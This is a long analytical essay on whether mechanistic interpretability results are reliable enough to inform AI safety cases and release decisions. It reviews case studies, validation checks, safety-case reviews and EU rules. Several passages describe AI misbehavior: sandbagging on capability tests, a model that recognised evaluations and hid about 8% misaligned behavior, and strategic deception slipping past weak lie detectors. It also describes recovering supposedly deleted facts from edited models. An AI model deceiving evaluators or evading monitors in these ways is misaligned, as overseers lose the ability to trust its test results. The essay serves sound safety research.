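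This error also affected a practical choice, since researchers had used tracing to decide which layers to edit. The consequences for the edits themselves were limited. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were a poor reason for choosing ROME's usual layers, but they did not find that ROME failed at those layers.

A more serious safety error would be to treat a successful edit as proof of deletion. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* and recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models 38% of the time. Some attacks extracted traces of the fact from intermediate layers, and others used rephrased questions. A developer who had checked only the model's answer to the original question would have wrongly concluded that the fact was gone. The cause would be an incomplete test of the edit, regardless of how the layer was chosen.

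### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could detect harmful intent in users' prompts before relying on them to do so. The test included kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The team published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations performed almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data well. A classifier using about 20 features could fit the training data and handle similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

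The classifier might have done worse in this comparison because the autoencoder had discarded useful information, or because the classifier used too few features. To find out which, the team trained another probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of each activation, which let it use every feature. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for the task.

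Sparse autoencoders had usually been trained on general text, so the team also trained them further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. The autoencoders' features also helped the team notice and remove misleading patterns in the training data. The ordinary probes benefited from this cleanup too, so the comparison may slightly understate how much the autoencoders helped.

Comparison with a simpler method exposed the sparse classifier's weakness before it was deployed. If someone had tested the classifier only on familiar prompts, it would have looked adequate, but in deployment it would have missed new kinds of harmful requests. The result influenced the team's decision to give sparse autoencoders less priority. In December 2025, the team announced a broader shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure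 progress.

For a known danger with good training data, the probe was simpler and more accurate, but this does not show that probes are better for every safety purpose. A probe needs labeled examples of what it should detect, while an analyst can browse an autoencoder's features without knowing what to look for.

### How far each error reached

| Case | What failed | What exposed it | Furthest point reached |
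|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic neurons | A few strong neurons stood in for a change across all MLP layers | Ablation, patching and a sum over all neurons | Mechanistic claim |
| Fact editing | Researchers used tracing results to answer a different question | Edits at many layers | Research decisions about where to edit |
| Harmful intent | The sparse autoencoder lost useful information | Comparison with a simple probe on unfamiliar prompts | No wrong safety conclusion, because the team tested the tool first |
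| Anthropic's risk rating | No approximation identified | Incidents during cybersecurity tests | Safety conclusion, for other reasons |

Researchers have also corrected the overly simple claim that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations.

Only the toxicity and harmful-intent cases are clear examples of approximation error, and neither is known to have led to a mistake about whether a model was safe to release. The fact-editing case came closest to a wrong decision, but mainly because of a faulty inference. In all three research cases, the correction came from testing the analysis on the task it was supposed to inform, and a higher faithfulness score would not have been enough.

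These cases also involved openly available models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, so anyone could repeat the original experiments and add a missing control. Even so, the revised account of toxicity appeared about ten months after the original, and the challenge to causal tracing appeared almost a year after the method. A developer can train and release several models in that time.

### How visible would a wrong release decision be?

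To show that an approximation led to a wrong release decision, someone would have to repeat the analysis with a more accurate method, find a different result, and show that the difference would have changed the decision. Each of these steps would be difficult for an outsider.

Repeating the analysis requires access to the model's activations, which developers of the leading closed models do not give the public. Even expert evaluators may not have it. For the summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to contribute to AI research using API access and some information from Anthropic. This access is enough to test behavior but not to check whether an NLA described an activation correctly. METR had much more internal information for a separate report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so developers can provide wider access.

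*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Simula could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, partly because Anthropic had used internal testing systems and settings unavailable to the public. Simula noted that similar practices are common across the industry. Outsiders would find an internal analysis even harder to reproduce, because they would also need the model's activations.

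Linking an error to a decision is difficult even with full access, because developers combine many kinds of evidence without a fixed formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then settles close risk judgments by "vibes", though he mostly agreed with the resulting decisions. Unless someone states in advance which internal finding would block a release, no one can later show that a wrong finding allowed it.

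Misbehavior after release would not show whether such an error had led to a wrong safety conclusion either. Investigators would probably look first for weak safeguards, unusual prompts or gaps in behavioral testing, and one of these might be the cause. But an internal analysis that wrongly found the model safe could also have contributed without leaving separate evidence. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

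The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose each such error had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public. If there had been ten errors, the chance that none became public would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Nobody knows the real chance of an error becoming public, but it is probably low because of the barriers to access. However, internal analysis has so far played a limited part in release decisions, so errors may have had few opportunities to change one.

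Developers would report some errors themselves. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists mislabeled figures and a mistaken description of one result, corrected two days after publication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for popular open models, so outsiders can measure how often the method is wrong on those models, but they still can't check what it found in Claude.

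## What checks could be required before an analysis informs a deployment decision?

Before a release, a developer or regulator could require tests like those that exposed the faults in the toxicity, fact-editing and harmful-intent cases, instead of leaving critics to run them later. An analysis that helps rule out a danger needs more thorough testing than one that only suggests where to look, which can be rough.

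### Matching checks to claims

| Claim | Checks | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This component contributes to the behavior | Exact patching, repeated with another kind of ablation and on fresh prompts | The effect disappears or changes sign |
| These components carry out the behavior | The same for each named component, plus new searches on resampled data and removal of the whole circuit from the full model | The behavior survives the removal |
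| This monitor detects the behavior | Hit and false alarm rates on unfamiliar inputs, compared with those of a simple probe | The probe does better |
| The model lacks the behavior's mechanism | Recovery of planted mechanisms, exact patching of a random sample of low-ranked components, and behavioral tests designed to bring the capability out | The method misses planted mechanisms |

Exact patching removes the gradient's error but still depends on the replacement value, so the analyst also needs a second kind of ablation. When an approximation has no exact substitute, the analyst should report its error in the units of the claim. Suppose an attribution graph implies that a group of features raises a refusal score by 0.5. If estimates from similar graphs typically differ from the measured effect by 0.4, the graph gives little information about the size of the effect. If it had implied an effect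 of 5, the same error would hardly matter. An overall figure such as the share of variance explained doesn't allow this comparison.

One team can test the whole procedure, including the analyst's judgment, by training a hidden goal into a model and asking a second team to find it. Because the first team knows the goal, it can check whether the analysis reached the right answer, which a faithfulness score can't show. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends such exercises in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

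### Why "the model lacks X" needs more evidence

A single exact measurement can establish that a component contributes to a behavior on the prompts tested, but a claim of absence covers every component, combination of components and input. Lin and Liu point out that an ablation with no effect may mean only that the model spreads the concept across many places. For example, if 50 neurons each supply 2% of a signal, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

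The value of finding nothing therefore depends on how often the search would have found the mechanism if it were there. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and the search never raises a false alarm:

| Share of such mechanisms that the search finds | Chance that the model has one after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

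With a detection rate of 20%, a clean result is barely worth reporting.

Analysts can estimate a method's detection rate by testing it on planted mechanisms, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If the method finds all 20 planted mechanisms, an analyst can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of mechanisms of that kind. Getting that limit below 1% would require about 300 planted mechanisms, with none missed. Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, in which case the detection rate for the latter would be lower.

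### What a screening test lets through

With thousands of components, an analyst may want to patch only those whose estimates look doubtful. The reliability score from Zhang and Wang is a screening test of this kind. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the unreliable estimates, and 36% of its flags were correct. For 1,000 components, these rates give approximately:

| | Unreliable | Reliable | Total |
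|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Passed | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

Patching the 400 flagged components exactly would correct the 144 unreliable estimates among them, but would also require 256 unnecessary measurements. The 18 unreliable estimates that passed the check would remain. This is acceptable if the claim concerns a few named components, since the analyst will patch those anyway. But a claim that no other component matters could be wrong, because any of the 18 components with these estimates might matter.

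Patching a random sample of the components that passed would help. A sample of 100 would contain three of the 18 on average, and would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one. The analyst would therefore learn that the group includes bad estimates, and roughly how many. But to find all 18, the analyst would have to patch all 600, which is the work the screening was meant to avoid.

Many of the missed errors may be harmless, because an estimate counts as unreliable if it is off by more than 50%, even when both it and the true effect are tiny. Zhang and Wang found that the score was higher for an unreliable estimate than for a reliable one 70% of the time across all the components in Pythia-410M, but over 97% of the time in every model tested once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects. Excluding the quarter with the smallest activation changes worked about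 as well, and an analyst can do this before exact patching, when the true effects are still unknown.

All these rates could differ in another model or task, so a developer who relied on the score would need to measure them again on the model being considered for release.

### What the checks cost

Exact patching takes little compute when the list of components is short. Checking 26 heads on 100 prompts takes 2,600 extra runs, and repeating this with a second ablation doubles the number. Patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes only 1,024 runs per prompt, but a large model has far too many neurons to patch each one.

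Partial correction can also save much of the compute. For GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, Zhang and Wang corrected only the heads with high scores and got 97% of the improvement of correcting every head, with 28% of the compute. On models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, a small fraction of the time integrated gradients would need.

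Repeating an analysis multiplies the work. Running a circuit search with three kinds of ablation on five resampled datasets takes 15 searches. Testing an analysis on planted mechanisms requires further training for each altered copy of the model, and a team to search it. Skilled people's time may well be scarcer than computing power.

### Stating the assumptions

Measurements can't replace an explicit statement of what the analyst took for granted. Lin and Liu proposed in May 2026 that every interpretability paper making a causal claim should:

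1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect object identification circuit, the list of assumptions would include three: the circuit contains every pathway behind the behavior, patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the logit difference captures the behavior of interest. Later researchers questioned the assumption about dormant pathways, and Lin and Liu argue that stating it at the start would have given reviewers a reason to ask about it.

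Researchers had attributed behavior to individual sparse autoencoder features, which assumes that an autoencoder recovers the model's own features. But in 2025, other researchers found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit such statements is weaker than their argument. One person rated the ten papers in their first audit. Two people then rated 30 papers and again found no section on these assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract seldom shows whether a paper contains a particular section. The two raters also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers gave a validation score, such as faithfulness, instead of a statement of assumptions.

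Lin and Liu wrote their proposal for conferences, but its fifth requirement would be especially useful in a release decision, because a developer would have to work out in advance whether a failed assumption would change the decision or only a detail of the explanation.

### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence for such arguments, including mechanistic evidence, test results, expert judgment, formal methods and data from actual use. It cautions that arguments that rely on understanding each component, as in traditional engineering, can't fully apply to large neural networks.

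In one of the most explicit safety cases so far, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm, and behavioral tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a review that took six outside reviewers about four person-months. They concluded that the safety case's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. The tests measured behavior, while the safety claim was about missing internal capabilities. The reviewers also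 found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

Analysis of the model's internals might narrow this gap, but the reviewers' three criteria would apply to it too. They asked whether the tests measured the intended ability, whether the results were robust, and whether they carried over to deployment. An internal analysis would need similar checks of whether a feature labeled "stealth" really represents stealth, and whether its apparent absence holds up under other methods and on unfamiliar inputs.

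Even with better evidence about stealth, the argument would have had another weakness. If a model can cause severe harm through an ordinary mistake or without much stealth, proving that it lacks stealth doesn't establish that it is safe. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, though nobody had acted covertly.

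The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model. They recommend that reviewers ask for a clear statement of which decision a safety case supports and how long the case remains valid. An expiry condition matters particularly for analysis of a model's internals, because further training can make a transcoder outdated without changing its completeness score much.

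*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check on idealizations that aren't literally true but help people understand something, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods." A developer would have to identify each one and show that it is true enough for the decision at hand.

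Frozen normalization may be accurate enough for a decision that depends on which answer a model ranks highest, but not for one that depends on why the model assigns that answer a high probability.

Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The decision-maker may defer to specialists after explaining why that trust is justified. For example, an executive needn't know how to train a transcoder, but should know if more than a third of the influence in its graphs comes from error nodes.

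Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The method led them to replace the decision about whether to deploy the agent with a less critical one about whether to invest in more controls and evidence. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, and they had little real evidence to evaluate. The trial suggests the method can expose gaps, but not that it improves actual release decisions.

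### What the EU code and companies ask for

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Enforcement was due to start a year later and can include demands for access to a model or for its recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other appropriate methods.

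The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code covers only the providers of the most advanced models. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Developers who sign the code also accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, and that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

The code requires developers to use test methods that minimize both underestimation of a model's abilities and deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Internal analysis of evaluation awareness could help with this. Developers must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, for example to activations and gradients, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outsiders could then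 repeat an internal analysis. Developers are exempt from the access requirement if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

None of these provisions sets an error limit for internal analysis or specifies which ablations to use. The closest they come is general scientific standards. METR's template safety framework (2025), partly derived from the code, includes internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, safety margins and open-ended testing. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives practical advice on the first three, but mainly for benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people do something.

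Analysts could require exact patching with suitable controls to check a circuit's internal validity, and tests on unfamiliar inputs to check its external validity. For the result to count as reproducible, a search on resampled data would have to lead to the same conclusion.

Company documents also mostly address evaluations in general. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports state the claim tested and share the available evidence that the result is valid. It also asks evaluators to explain how they checked for distortions, such as a model exploiting shortcuts in the scoring. Google DeepMind uses its safety framework to evaluate whether models reach critical capability levels in misuse, AI research and misalignment. Anthropic goes further in practice by publishing analyses of model internals in its system cards, though without error rates.

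### Cost, proof and gaming

If regulators required expensive checks for every internal analysis, some developers might stop doing these analyses or publishing them. Regulators could partly address this by applying the strictest checks only when a developer uses an analysis to argue that a risk is lower. A finding that raises concern should count even if it is rough, because it mainly leads people to look again.

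Requiring proven error bounds would be premature. Current proofs cover only tiny networks or very narrow claims, so no analysis of a deployed model would meet the requirement. Developers can still label each error figure as measured on a sample, estimated or proved, and regulators can refuse to treat an estimate as a guarantee.

Any fixed check can also become a target. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such statements but miss strategic deception. Cross-layer transcoders can similarly raise their replacement score by skipping steps that the model takes. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. Planted mechanisms would work better as a check if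 outsiders chose them, kept them secret and changed them for each model.

### Task performance or approximation error?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team argues that researchers should evaluate even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, not by approximation error. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error of sparse autoencoders. Looking back, it could not say how low the error needed to be, or what a smaller error meant for the intended uses. It learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

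The team's main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this using a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

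This argument is strong for monitors and for any danger that researchers can reproduce in a test. A method that fails at the task isn't useful, even if its approximation error is low. But even in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, task performance wasn't quite enough by itself. Misbehavior could have increased because the intervention damaged the model in some other way, which the Google DeepMind team calls a core difficulty of such work. The comparison with random directions helped to address this difficulty.

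The argument is weaker for dangers nobody has anticipated, since there is no task on which to test a method. The size of the approximation error then at least indicates how much of the computation the analyst could not see. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, argues that a focus on task metrics will crowd out understanding altogether. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may be invented and cannot be traced to specific parts of an activation.

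Planted mechanisms offer something to both sides. They are a task with a known answer, and finding them requires some understanding of the model.

### Should a decision rely on internal analysis at all?

Some researchers doubt that better checks will ever make internal analysis dependable. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, told Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

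Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a model whose weights fill terabytes. They say it will omit rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often where the risks are. They cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, researchers found components involved in a task, but these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

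Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, published after their essay, fits this advice fairly well, since it relied on a single direction in the activations. But such directions are also simplifications that can miss rare cases or have side effects, so they need the same controls and tests on unfamiliar inputs.

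The argument about rare cases is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has no problems. It is a weaker objection to using internal analysis to find problems, because an incomplete explanation can still expose one. Behavioral tests also miss rare cases, and a model that detects a test can deliberately behave well, so a developer who gave up internal analysis would still be relying on imperfect evidence.

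An unreliable check can be valuable if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other checks. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal analysis misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of dangerous models get past both. If internal analysis misses every model that the behavioral tests miss, 20% get past both. Analysts can make the misses less correlated by examining a random sample of ordinary transcripts as well as those that behavioral monitoring has flagged.
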